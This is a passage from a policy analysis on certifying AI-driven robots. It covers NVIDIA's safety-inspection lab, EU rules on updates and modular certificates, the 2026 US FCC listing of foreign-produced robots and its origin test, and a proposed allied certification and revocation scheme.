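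Even if the lab certified that the computer was correctly integrated, Agility or any other maker would still have to prove most of what matters to a person standing next to the robot. The maker needs a risk assessment for the actual use, a failure rate for the complete safety function, and measured stopping distances on the floors where the robot will work. It also has to show that the robot can stop without falling on someone and that its AI detects people often enough.

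### Supplier and inspector

NVIDIA earns money when robot makers choose Halos, and its lab then judges how well they have used it. A refusal could delay a customer's product or send the customer to a competitor. ANAB (2026) announced the accreditation as an advance for "independent assurance", but its certificate classes the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body, the category for inspectors who belong to an organisation involved with the products they inspect.

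Accredited inspection bodies must meet ISO/IEC 17020, which requires a Type C body to separate inspection from its other work and normally bars anyone who designed or supplied an item from inspecting it. The body must also keep checking for threats to its impartiality. These rules reduce the pressure on individual inspectors, but their company still has a commercial interest in the result.

The rules for notified bodies are much stricter. Under the Machinery Regulation, they may not design, make or supply the products they assess, offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence, or tie their assessors' pay to the number or results of assessments. NVIDIA could hardly meet these conditions when assessing a robot that relies on NVIDIA's own safety system.

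There is still a good case for NVIDIA's lab, because NVIDIA knows its chips better than any outsider and its engineers are likely to spot mistakes in using their safety features. But NVIDIA advertises that makers don't have to re-evaluate the platform from scratch, so an error in the earlier assessment could pass into every robot built on it. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland may also be asked to rely on parts they have already approved. NVIDIA also convenes the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, which gives it influence over the standards, although other members have to agree to the text. A certification company could limit the risk of inherited errors by retesting a few of the pre-assessed functions on each new robot, for example by injecting faults and checking that the motors stop.

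### A security patch and a new movement model

Suppose the hospital robot's command gate is certified, and two updates arrive in the same week. One fixes a security flaw in the Wi-Fi setup program. The other replaces the movement model with a version that is better at opening doors.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a *substantial modification* to a machine already in use requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that alter the safety controls or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, which could include a hospital that installs another company's model in its robot.

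The integrator makes the first decision about its own updates, and the authorities can challenge that decision later. If a notified body has approved a design, the maker has to report changes that could affect the approval, and the body decides whether it needs to examine them. The likely outcomes for the hospital robot are as follows.

| Update | What could affect safety | Likely reassessment |
|---|---|---|
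| Wi-Fi patch in an isolated partition | Very little, if the isolation holds | The integrator's own tests |
| Patch to the hypervisor | The separation that protects the gate | Review by whoever assessed the separation |
| New movement model, same gate | New movements, loads and kinds of contact | The integrator's tests and a new look at its risk assessment |
| New neural network for detecting people, inside the gate | The safety function itself | Probably a notified body |

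The Wi-Fi patch should go out quickly. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to repair flaws without delay and, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from new features. According to its introduction, an update that only reduces a security risk isn't normally a substantial modification. The integrator should therefore release the patch separately from the movement model. Otherwise, the hospital would have to choose between leaving the flaw unpatched and accepting a model that nobody has finished testing.

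The movement model needs more care, even if the law doesn't require an outside assessor. To open a door, a robot has to pull with a force the old model may never have used, and it may swing the door into someone on the other side. The gate limits the robot's own speed and force, but its risk assessment may not have covered the door.

### Modular certificates and change plans

A *modular certificate* covers one part of the robot under stated conditions, and it remains valid when another part changes as long as those conditions still hold. In one form, described by the European Commission's expert group in April, a machine with a valid certificate under the old directive can keep it and add a supplementary certificate that covers only cybersecurity, AI safety, or both. Certification under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also count towards the Machinery Regulation's security requirements.

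Modular certificates work only if the modules can't interfere with each other. If the movement model runs on the same kernel as the gate, a change to one might slow down the other, so an assessor would have to examine both. Isolating them therefore makes later certification cheaper, and it also makes attacks harder. It doesn't help with problems that arise from how the modules work together, such as when the gate's checks are correct for handling boxes but the model has started opening doors.

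A *pre-approved change plan* sets out future changes before the product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices with AI. The maker describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the effect on patients, and can then make those changes without a new application.

The Machinery Regulation could allow something similar, because it doesn't count a planned change as a substantial modification. But it doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, so a maker could try to cover every future model with a sentence as vague as "we will improve the robot's AI". A credible plan for the hospital robot would allow a new movement model only if the body, the gate and the list of tasks stayed the same. It would require enough test deliveries to detect a small drop in success, and set a limit on how often the gate had to correct the model.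 An update that let the robot open doors would add a new task, so it would fall outside the plan and need a new risk assessment.

An outside body could also examine how the maker designs and tests its models, and approve that quality system instead of a single version. This might suit frequent updates, but it has the same weakness as certifying carmakers' update procedures, because it judges the process and not the finished model.

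All these arrangements depend on the integrator knowing when the model changes. If the American company replaces a model in its data centre without notice, the hospital could have a valid certificate for a combination of software that is no longer in use.

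## The United States rule on where robots are made

The newest American rule depends on where a company assembles a robot and how much of the cost of its parts is American, whereas the European laws mainly set requirements for the robot's design and its maker's procedures. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorizes electronic devices before they go on sale, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The FCC cannot authorize equipment on this list, so companies generally can't import, market or sell new models of these robots in the United States.

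The list comes from the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, under which the FCC can add equipment only after Congress or the government's security agencies determine that it poses an unacceptable risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House sent such a determination on 27 July, and the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) concludes that the law then required the listing. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* points out that the FCC didn't reassess the security judgment. Anyone who challenges the listing in court will therefore have to address the FCC's lack of discretion to refuse it.

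The early entries on the list named companies, such as Huawei and ZTE in 2021. Since December 2025 the government has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products. It started with drones, then added home internet routers, and in July added robots and power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

### Which robots the rule covers

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. A robot is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

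- It can move around on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

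The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights, so moving the AI to a data centre doesn't exempt a robot. The definition includes humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots, and an FCC spokesperson confirmed that it includes robot vacuums, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*.

The rule excludes connected vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, certain medical devices (such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs), and robots fixed in place for industrial or medical use. A factory arm bolted to the floor is exempt, but probably not if it is mounted on a self-driving base. A humanoid that fetches boxes is unlikely to count as a medical device just because it works in a hospital.

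Companies can still import and sell models that the FCC authorized before 28 July, and owners can keep using them. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) warns that this protection does not cover models without an authorization on that date, even if finished units were already in a warehouse. *FCC Robotics FAQ Resource Center*, which Tennant wrote for customers of its cleaning robots, says that the company's current robots remain available and that the bigger issue is new models.

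The rule also does not affect purchases by the federal government, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). This is surprising for a rule based on national security, since government buildings are obvious targets for spying. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) describes a bill that would close part of this gap. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed on 22 July, would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids produced by foreign adversaries, including China.

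### The evidence

The agencies gave two reasons for the listing. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and the robots' network connections could let attackers spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

According to Squire Patton Boggs and Sidley, the evidence includes a flaw that could spread from one humanoid to others nearby, a preinstalled backdoor in robot dogs, and a flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. These descriptions match UniPwn, the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1, and the flaw in the DJI Romo. The flaws were real, but no published account reports that a government used them.

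The determination on power inverters, issued the same day, includes a case in which a foreign manufacturer, after a commercial dispute with a distributor, remotely disabled inverters it had already sold. The robot cases include no such incident, but this one is useful evidence for the robot rule too because it shows that a maker may be willing to switch off its customers' equipment.

The evidence on robots is mostly about China, including Chinese laser scanners and a Chinese law on disclosing software flaws, but the rule applies to every foreign country. Squire Patton Boggs argues that the agencies made a much less specific case against robots from allied countries, and that it is therefore fair to question treating all foreign production alike. The rule also doesn't address flaws in robots that count as American. Sidley explains that a robot that passes the origin test is not covered equipment,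 so it needs no security approval from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It may still need the FCC's ordinary authorization, but a shared password or an open Bluetooth connection wouldn't make it fail the origin test.

### Working the origin test

A robot is "foreign-produced" if it doesn't qualify as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American standard, which was written for government purchasing. To qualify, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029. A company generally has to count a component as foreign if it doesn't know the component's origin.

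Suppose a company assembles a robot in the United States from $20,000 of components, of which $9,000 are American, $8,000 are Japanese and German, and $3,000 are Chinese. The American share is 45%, so the robot does not meet the rule.

For its own purchases, the Defense Department has a version of the standard that counts components from "qualifying countries" together with American ones. Japan and Germany are qualifying countries, so the same robot would reach 17,000 ÷ 20,000, or 85%. But the agencies adopted the general standard, and Sidley warns companies not to use the defence version. The table applies both methods to the original robot and three variations.

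| Components | American share | Under the robot rule | Share with allied parts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 American, $8,000 allied, $3,000 Chinese | 45% | Foreign-produced | 85% |
| Chinese parts replaced with American ones at the same price | 60% | Foreign-produced | 100% |
| Chinese parts replaced with American ones at twice the price | 65.2% | Domestic until 2029 | 100% |
| $13,500 American, $6,500 Chinese | 67.5% | Domestic until 2029 | 67.5% |

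The robot in the second row fails the test even though it has no Chinese parts. The robot in the last row passes with more than twice as many Chinese parts by cost as the original, and those parts could include every motor drive. The third row shows that a company can also improve its share by paying more for American parts. The test measures how much a robot's production depends on foreign suppliers in general. It is a poor measure of whether one of those suppliers could take control of the robot, because a cheap radio or drive can matter more for security than an expensive frame.

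Sidley notes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, so a robot that passes the test could run a Chinese AI model. The rule on routers is stricter on this point because it also counts design and development abroad.

The FCC lists finished robots but not their components, so the rule doesn't stop an American company from importing Chinese actuators for its own robots. A separate FCC rule, in force since 13 October, covers some components. According to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, this second rule can bar a product that contains "logic-bearing" parts from a company named on the Covered List, and the FCC has already used it against two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. But the rule applies only to named companies, and the August version of the list doesn't name Unitree.

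### A disputed exception

The 45% robot might still pass, because the Buy American standard has an exception for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products that companies already sell in quantity. For these, the government generally waives the component test and requires only that the product be made in the United States. Morgan Lewis treats this exception as part of the test for robots, as does Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

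The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disagrees in its essay *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*. It argues that the exception applies to government "acquisitions", while the Covered List governs sale, marketing and importation. The foundation wants the FCC to confirm this, partly because the exception would favour established companies over start-ups that haven't sold anything yet.

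If the exception applies, a robot assembled in the United States entirely from Chinese parts could count as domestic, provided that the assembly qualified as manufacturing. Otherwise, many American robot makers would need special permission to sell their next model. A company with a completely new robot would be unwise to rely on the exception, because it would be hard to show that the robot is already sold in quantity before its sale is permitted.

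### Conditional Approval

A company whose robot fails the origin test can ask for a *Conditional Approval*, which exempts a particular model or class of robots from the list. Only the Department of War can grant one for robots, although the Department of Homeland Security can also grant them for drones, routers and inverters. The FCC forwards the application and publishes the result.

Morgan Lewis and Squire Patton Boggs describe what an application must contain:

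- The company's full ownership, including anyone with 5% or more, the nationality of its directors and senior executives, and any foreign government's funding or influence.
- A detailed list of components with the country each comes from, the share of supply that depends on each country, and any part with only one supplier.
- Where the company designs, assembles and tests the robot, where its software comes from, and who is responsible for updates.
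- Why the company doesn't already make the robot in the United States, and whether other suppliers exist.
- A dated plan for moving production to the United States, with expected hiring, factory space and investment over the next one to five years.

A company officer must certify the application, and the company must report progress to the department every quarter. Applications are due by 1 January 2028, but the department has no deadline for answering. Its decisions are final, and the guidance describes no appeal. A company that knowingly breaks the terms or misleads the government loses its approval and can't apply again.

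The department considers whether the robot threatens national security or makes the supply chain less resilient, and whether the company is committed to manufacturing in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, even with a generous plan to move production.

Very little of this concerns engineering. The origin of the software and responsibility for updates are relevant to the integration layer, but neither law firm's list includes security test results, a description of how the robot starts up, or an account of who holds its signing keys. Squire Patton Boggs writes that the process "bears little resemblance to a product certification". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes it as closer to a manufacturing commitment than a purely technical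 audit. The department may request more information, so it could examine a robot's software closely, but a buyer cannot tell from the approval whether it did.

The first approvals for robots came on 9 September, six weeks after the listing. They went to four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. American buyers can tell from the approvals that the department accepted Husqvarna's application, but not whether each mower has its own login to the company's servers, the protection that Hookii's mowers lacked.

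Companies from other friendly countries have also won approvals for drones and routers. The FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft Systems and Routers* (2026), published in August, lists Finland's Nokia, Austria's Air6 System and Switzerland's Verity. Squire Patton Boggs cites a Reuters report that officials were expected to exempt many non-Chinese robot suppliers too. But none of the robot approvals and waivers announced by late October exempted allied producers as a group, and ground robots have no equivalent of the military's cleared list for drones. A German or Japanese company still has to apply and promise to move production to the United States.

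### How the listing nearly blocked security patches

The listing would have had a dangerous side effect on robots already in use. Makers of authorized devices can normally make *permissive changes*, which don't require a new authorization. Class I changes are minor and generally need no filing, while Class II changes require the maker to submit test results. In October 2025 the FCC barred permissive changes to equipment on the Covered List, starting in December.

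When the FCC listed foreign-produced robots as a category, it also made the older models covered equipment. Their makers could still have sold them but couldn't have updated them, even to fix a security flaw. American owners could have missed repairs like Unitree's September firmware for the G1 EDU.

The FCC's engineering office prevented this with a waiver on the same day. The *Waiver of Prohibitions on Certain Class I and Class II Permissive Changes* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security patches and updates that keep a robot working or compatible with other systems.

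The waiver clearly covers a patch for a robot's Wi-Fi setup program. It is less clear whether the waiver covers a new movement model that lets the robot open doors, because that adds an ability instead of preserving one. The waiver also doesn't address models that run in a data centre. This uncertainty matters for AI-driven robots because their makers expect to improve them mainly through new models.

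The waiver lasts only 29 months from the listing. A hospital that bought an authorized foreign robot in late 2028 could lose access to patches within weeks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, normally requires at least five years of security updates. The FCC will probably extend the waiver, as it did for drones and routers in May 2026, and it also plans permanent rules, but a hospital can't be sure of either when it signs a contract.

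The FCC's decision to allow these updates means that a foreign maker can still send new software to all its authorized robots in the country, which is the channel that worries security officials most. The waiver requires no independent security check of that software. Blocking updates would have been worse, because it would have left known vulnerabilities unpatched for anyone to exploit. Requiring a second signature from a party that had examined the update would have reduced both risks, but no American body is currently set up to provide one for robots.

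### Intel's vehicles

The software waiver doesn't cover hardware. If a supplier stops making a radio chip or a sensor, the maker of an older foreign robot may need a separate waiver to substitute another part.

The chipmaker Intel was the first to get a waiver for a robot. It has used automated vehicles to carry materials around its American factories for more than 20 years. Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*, reports that Intel feared the vehicles would no longer receive equipment updates, which could hinder chip production. In its petition of 16 October, Intel said that it had found no proven American alternative and that replacing the vehicles would take years. Intel was not certain that the rule covered them, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026).

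The FCC agreed six days later. The order lets Intel use, maintain and modify the vehicles listed in its petition for one year, so the company will face the same problem again in October 2027 if they still need work. The order doesn't help other owners of similar machines. The agency granted the waiver because of the possible disruption to American chip manufacturing, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). The decision shows that the FCC can quickly grant an exception when the rule threatens another national priority, but a small hospital with three delivery robots and no specialist lawyers would have a harder time making its case.

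### The connected-vehicle rule

The United States has already tried a more targeted approach with cars. The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule restricts products with links to China or Russia rather than all foreign products. It addresses a similar danger, that a foreign adversary might spy through networked machines full of sensors or take control of them.

| | Robot rule | Connected-vehicle rule |
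|---|---|---|
| Reason for a ban | Assembly abroad, or too few American components by cost | A link to China or Russia |
| Software | Its origin doesn't decide whether the rule applies | A separate ban, starting with model year 2027 |
| Hardware | All components count, according to cost | Connectivity hardware, starting with model year 2030 |
| Parts from Germany or Japan | Count as foreign | Allowed, unless the supplier has a link to China or Russia |
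| Time to adapt | None for new models | Several years |

A rule like this for robots would fit the known attacks better, because regulators would examine who supplies the radios and the software that controls them. A German company wouldn't have to move its factory. The $20,000 robot would pass if its $3,000 of Chinese parts were gears and frames, but not if they included its Wi-Fi module.

However, a rule limited to connectivity hardware and software could miss harmful firmware in a motor drive. It would also be harder to enforce, because regulators would have to trace who wrote the software and who controls its suppliers, and a company could hide a Chinese link behind a subsidiary. The origin test needs little more than invoices and a factory address. Neither approach would catch careless mistakes by trusted companies, such as the missing login on the American-made Vision 60.

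### Supporters and critics

The government's case is stronger on supply than on hacking. If a foreign country stops exporting robots or spare parts, American factories and hospitals could run short even if every robot's software is perfect. Exports from an ally could stop too, for example if a war closed shipping routes. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the listing as a way to secure "America's critical supply chains". Given this supply risk, it is reasonable to count Japanese parts as foreign, although a country that loses access to allied suppliers may become less secure in the meantime.

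The Foundation for American Innovation supports a strict origin test for everyone who makes robots in the United States. It acknowledges critics' point that the American component industry is underdeveloped and that the 65% threshold may be very difficult to meet at first. Precision screws, for example, come mostly from German and Japanese companies. The foundation suggests that the Department of War publish clear criteria for approving American makers: assembly in the United States, components from secure allied suppliers, and a credible plan to switch to domestic parts. Allied parts would then help a robot get approval without counting towards the 65%.

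Users worry mainly about equipment they already depend on, as Intel did, but researchers often want the newest machine. The reference humanoid from NVIDIA and Unitree can generally reach American laboratories only if the FCC authorized the model before 28 July or the Department of War approves it. Approval is unlikely because the robot has a Chinese body. American companies also still ship few humanoids, so the Chinese analysts' warning about American research has some basis.

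Allied producers can object that the government presented little evidence against them but still asks them to move production. Squire Patton Boggs thinks they would do better to raise this in an application for Conditional Approval than in court. That may work for a company the size of Husqvarna, but a small Japanese maker of hospital robots might reasonably decide that the American market isn't worth a new factory. American hospitals would then lose a supplier even though nobody had accused it of wrongdoing.

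## How allied countries could certify the layer together

If several countries accepted the same certificate, a German or Japanese robot maker could prove the security of its software once instead of separately in each market. No allied certificate for robot integration software appears to exist as of December 2026. Governments haven't agreed on common requirements for one, and none seems to have promised to accept another country's tests.

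Private companies test robots against international standards. In October the Taiwanese company Techman Robot (2026) announced that the testing company DEKRA had certified it to security level 2 of IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the industrial security standard that covers components. Buyers anywhere can take that into account, but no government has to. NVIDIA says that 80 countries, including China, recognize the board that accredited its inspection lab. That recognition concerns the inspectors' competence and doesn't commit any country to accept a robot. GGBA's *CertX and SGS join NVIDIA's robotics safety program* reports that two more testing companies have joined the program. Robot makers now have more inspectors to choose from, but still no government backs the results.

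### Six arrangements to learn from

| Arrangement | Members | What members accept | Depth of checking | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | 36 countries in 2025, including the US, Japan and Germany | Security certificates for IT products | Laboratory tests, recognized up to a limit | The issuing body |
| EUCC | EU countries | Security certificates for IT products | Laboratory tests at two levels | Normally the issuing body |
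| UN vehicle agreement of 1958 | More than 50 parties, including Japan and Germany but not the US or China | Approvals of vehicles and parts | Tests set by each regulation | The issuing authority, but others can ban sales at home |
| Connected-device labels | Mostly pairs of countries | Security labels for consumer devices | From a maker's declaration to attempted break-ins | Each country, for its own label |
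| Blue UAS | The US alone | Nothing from other countries | Security tests and a check of where components come from | The US Defense Department |
| NATO Generic Vehicle Architecture | NATO countries that adopt it | Shared designs, not certificates | Each country checks its own vehicles | Nobody, since there is no certificate |

Common Criteria is the closest fit for allied certification. The maker writes a *security target*, a list of what the product protects and against whom. An approved laboratory tests those claims, and a government-run or government-supervised body issues the certificate. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. Common Criteria had 36 members in August 2025, according to its *News and Events*, with Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joining that summer.

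The German integrator could apply for such a certificate now, but it would choose its own claims and could leave out its cloud service. A *protection profile* prevents this by fixing the claims for a category of products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) recommends profiles for passports, payment terminals, security chips and the devices that record truck drivers' hours, but none for robots.

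Without a profile, other countries also accept less. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* explains that members recognize results up to evaluation level 4, out of 7, if the product follows a profile developed by an international group of experts, and only up to level 2 otherwise. A page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, confirms that members count a stricter evaluation only up to the limit. The integrator could pay for a much deeper test in Germany and get no official credit in Japan for the extra depth.

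The EUCC is the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) forbids self-assessment and sets two levels, "substantial" and "high", according to how capable an attacker the product must withstand. Certificates normally last up to five years. The issuing body can suspend a certificate for 42 days, and the national authority can extend that to a year.

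Private bodies issue certificates under the EUCC, but Common Criteria members expect a government to be involved. *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), from Sweden's certification authority CSEC, describes a compromise in which a government body licenses the private certifiers and reviews each certificate before it can carry the international mark. If the government body refuses the mark, the European certificate stays valid. An allied robot scheme could use the same arrangement to settle disputes.

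The UN vehicle agreement, which also underlies the update rules in Regulation 156, handles disagreement better than either. A country that applies a regulation has to accept approvals from the others that apply it. But if it finds that approved vehicles don't meet the requirements, it can ban their sale and use at home without waiting for the issuing country to agree. The ban can last until the fault is corrected.

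Device labels are quicker but less thorough. Singapore grades products on four levels, and only the upper two require laboratory tests. It has recognition agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea. Japan and the UK have agreed to recognize each other's basic requirements. A wider group met on 4 November. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) lists the Commission and 11 countries, including all those named above but not the United States. The members intend to set up a forum for cooperation while respecting one another's laws. It could be a good place to agree on a robot profile, although the labels cover matters like passwords and updates, not physical hazards such as a robot falling over.

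Blue UAS, the US Defense Department's list of cleared drones, has included Swiss and French models. Foreign makers can therefore qualify, but their governments have no say in the criteria or in removals. NATO's architecture for military land vehicles specifies how their electronics share power and data, and it uses DDS, the messaging standard that ROS 2 normally uses. The architecture does not certify products, but common interfaces would make certification cheaper by letting every laboratory connect the same test equipment to every robot.

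For robots, the best starting point seems to be a Common Criteria profile for the integration layer, combined with a right for each country to act within its own territory, as in the vehicle agreement. Common Criteria covers only security, so the safety functions would still need their own certificates.

### What the laboratory would test

A profile could turn the eight properties into tests that two laboratories can repeat and compare.

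| Property | Test | Evidence sent to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorized commands | Send commands with expired credentials and with another robot's, including through the maker's cloud service | List of every way to send a command, with results |
| Only approved software | Offer the main computer and the drives unsigned, outdated and mismatched files | Hashes of the approved versions and a list of who holds each signing key |
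| Isolation of faults | Give testers control of the AI partition and see whether they can reach the motor bus | Time spent, methods tried and anything they reached |
| Bounded movement | Send harmful commands and false sensor readings | Measured speeds, forces and distances |
| Response in time | Run every program at full load | The longest delays, not just the average |
| Control over data leaving the robot | Record all network and radio traffic for a month | Every destination and the amount sent |
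| Verifiable state | Alter one program and one drive's firmware, then request attestation | Whether the check exposed each change |
| Safe stopping and recovery | Stop the robot in mid-step, then restore its software | Video, impact forces and recovery time |

The isolation test follows the DARPA helicopter trials, in which the attackers started inside the camera partition. Starting inside is much more informative than starting outside, because a laboratory with only a few weeks to test may miss a way in that an attacker finds a year later.

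One laboratory would lead, with access to the source code, the wiring diagrams and the maker's servers. A laboratory in another member country would then repeat some of the tests, chosen at random after the first report is complete. If 6 of 60 results were wrong, repeating 15 tests would have about an 84% chance of catching at least one. Repeating tests wouldn't reveal a weakness to an attack that neither laboratory thought to try.

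Source code would stay with the lead laboratory. Other countries would receive the evidence in the table and a hash of the full file, so that nobody could change the file undetected after a dispute began. Under the EUCC, makers can already remove trade secrets from the published version of the security target, but not the security requirements or the assumed threats.

The certificate would list the software versions, the robot's body, the drive firmware and where the robot may work. It would not cover the quality of the AI model. In most tests, the laboratory could replace the model with a program that sends the most harmful commands its engineers can devise. If the gate stops those commands, changing the model matters less for the certificate, though the integrator must still test whether the new model does its job.

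### Updates after approval

The EUCC requires products sold under a certificate to be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. Robot software that changes every month can't meet that requirement unless changes can be approved quickly. Under the scheme's original rules, a maker whose patch procedure had been assessed in advance only had to report patches outside the certified part and send small planned changes for review. It could also install a repair for a critical flaw at once, while the laboratory re-evaluated the product. The Commission's December 2025 amendment treats the repair of an exploitable flaw as a major change, which requires re-evaluation.

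A robot certificate should keep the parallel route, because certified robots would stay vulnerable longer than uncertified ones if every repair had to wait for the laboratory. The integrator would send the repair to the laboratory within five working days, as the original EUCC rules required, and the robot would count as provisionally certified in the meantime. New movement models would follow the kind of change plan described in the section on existing certificates.

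Problems can also appear without any update. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) specifies independent monitoring that records how machines behave in service. If these records were kept where the maker can't edit them, a certification body would be able to see how often the command gate intervened after a machine was approved, which no test before the sale can measure.

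### Who can revoke, and how a robot finds out

If any member could revoke a certificate for everyone, politically motivated revocation would be a serious risk. Suppose ten countries take part, and each has a 2% chance per year of trying to revoke a given certificate for reasons unrelated to security. The chance that at least one tries is about 18% a year. If revocation required three countries to agree, and they acted independently, the chance would be under 0.1%. Allies don't act independently, so the true figure would be higher, but a three-country rule would still reduce the risk a lot.

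Such a rule takes time, so each country should be able to suspend a certificate within its own territory immediately. It would have to publish a test that others can repeat, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the country renewed it with evidence. Without these conditions, a government could use suspensions to protect its own robot makers.

When a certificate is suspended under the EUCC, the maker must notify its customers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the certificate's new status. For robots, members could also publish a signed, machine-readable list with a separate entry for each software version and country. If members issued the list every six hours and robots checked it every six hours, a change would reach a robot after six hours on average and twelve at most. Each list would expire after 24 hours, so an attacker who blocked new lists couldn't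 hide a revocation for more than a day.

Removing a version from the approved list must not shut down the robots running it. A robot whose version loses approval should finish its current task, return to its dock and accept only tasks away from people until someone updates it. Two countries should have to sign each list, because otherwise anyone who stole the single signing key could send every certified robot in the alliance back to its dock at once.

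### The hospital robot applies

The German integrator applies for a certificate in Germany and gives its source code to the laboratory. The American AI company keeps its weights secret. It only has to label each version of the model and give notice of changes.

The Chinese motor maker is outside the alliance and has no reason to open its firmware to allied inspectors, so the laboratory treats the original drives as untrusted. It certifies the robot with those drives only for areas that people can't enter while it works, such as a locked storeroom at night. For the robot to be certified for corridors with patients, the integrator has to replace the drive electronics, as described earlier, but can keep the Chinese mechanical parts.

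A Japanese laboratory then repeats 15 of the tests, some of them on the hospital's floors and Wi-Fi. Japan's authority reviews the file and adds the shared mark. The hospital receives a certificate for version 6 of the software.

Four months later, a researcher in Osaka finds a mistake in the settings that separate the robot's programs. Someone within Wi-Fi range can take over the setup program and raise the speed limit in the command gate. This is what might follow:

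| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the flaw to the integrator and to Japan's authority |
| 2 | Japanese testers reproduce the attack, and Japan suspends version 6 on its territory |
| 3 | Every connected certified robot in Japan has returned to its dock or works only away from people |
| 4 | The German body refuses to suspend the certificate |
| 9 | The integrator releases version 6.1, and the German laboratory starts to re-evaluate it |
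| 10 | Updated robots in Japan prove by attestation that they run 6.1 and return to normal work |
| 12 | Canada and South Korea reproduce the attack on version 6 and vote with Japan to revoke it |
| 40 | The laboratory finishes its work, and 6.1 receives a full certificate |

The German body may have legitimate reasons, since most of the robots it knows about work in fenced factories where no stranger gets within Wi-Fi range, and stopping them would be expensive. It may also be protecting a German company. The other members don't have to determine its motive. On day 12, version 6 loses the shared mark in all ten countries. Germany can keep a purely national certificate for it, much as a European certificate remains valid when a government refuses it the Common Criteria mark. German factories can keep using version 6, but their owners can see that three countries have rejected it.

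Under the EUCC's rules alone, Japan would have had no say in withdrawing the certificate. It would first need a recognition agreement with the EU, and even then the regulation leaves that decision to the issuing side. If the integrator also sold the robot in Europe and attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the integrator would at least have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Four positions

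Some companies and governments want domestic production first. Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, asks Washington for manufacturing incentives, tariffs, tax breaks for buyers and government purchases in *Safeguarding America's Humanoid Future*. It builds its robots in Oregon, in a factory designed for more than 10,000 a year, so tariffs on its competitors would help it directly. But it acknowledges that it has to import some components to control costs and meet safety requirements, and it wants to buy more of them at home or from allies. It also prefers voluntary standards to prescriptive regulation, so a voluntary allied certificate would suit it better than the American origin test, which counts allied parts as foreign.

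The British government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) favours pooled supply, with Britain relying on trusted partners for some parts rather than copying the whole global supply chain. The plan covers AI chips and aims to help British chip companies grow, so Britain wants the pool to include British designs. One of these, CHERI, builds memory protection into the processor. It can rule out whole classes of software flaws, which would strengthen the isolation between a robot's programs.

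Others want Europe, or their own country, to control the technology itself. In *When a foreign robot enters a European factory*, the French humanoid maker Wandercraft warns that imported robots could send industrial secrets and patients' data abroad. It is as wary of American software as of Chinese machines: "If the brain of your robots is American, your robot is American." It proposes using European AI models in European robots, with precision parts from Japan. Wandercraft, which calls itself the only European company to have mastered dynamic walking on two legs, would be one of the main beneficiaries if hospitals and defence companies had to buy European robots. Still, its concern about control applies to the hospital robot, which depends on an American model no matter how carefully a laboratory tests the other components.

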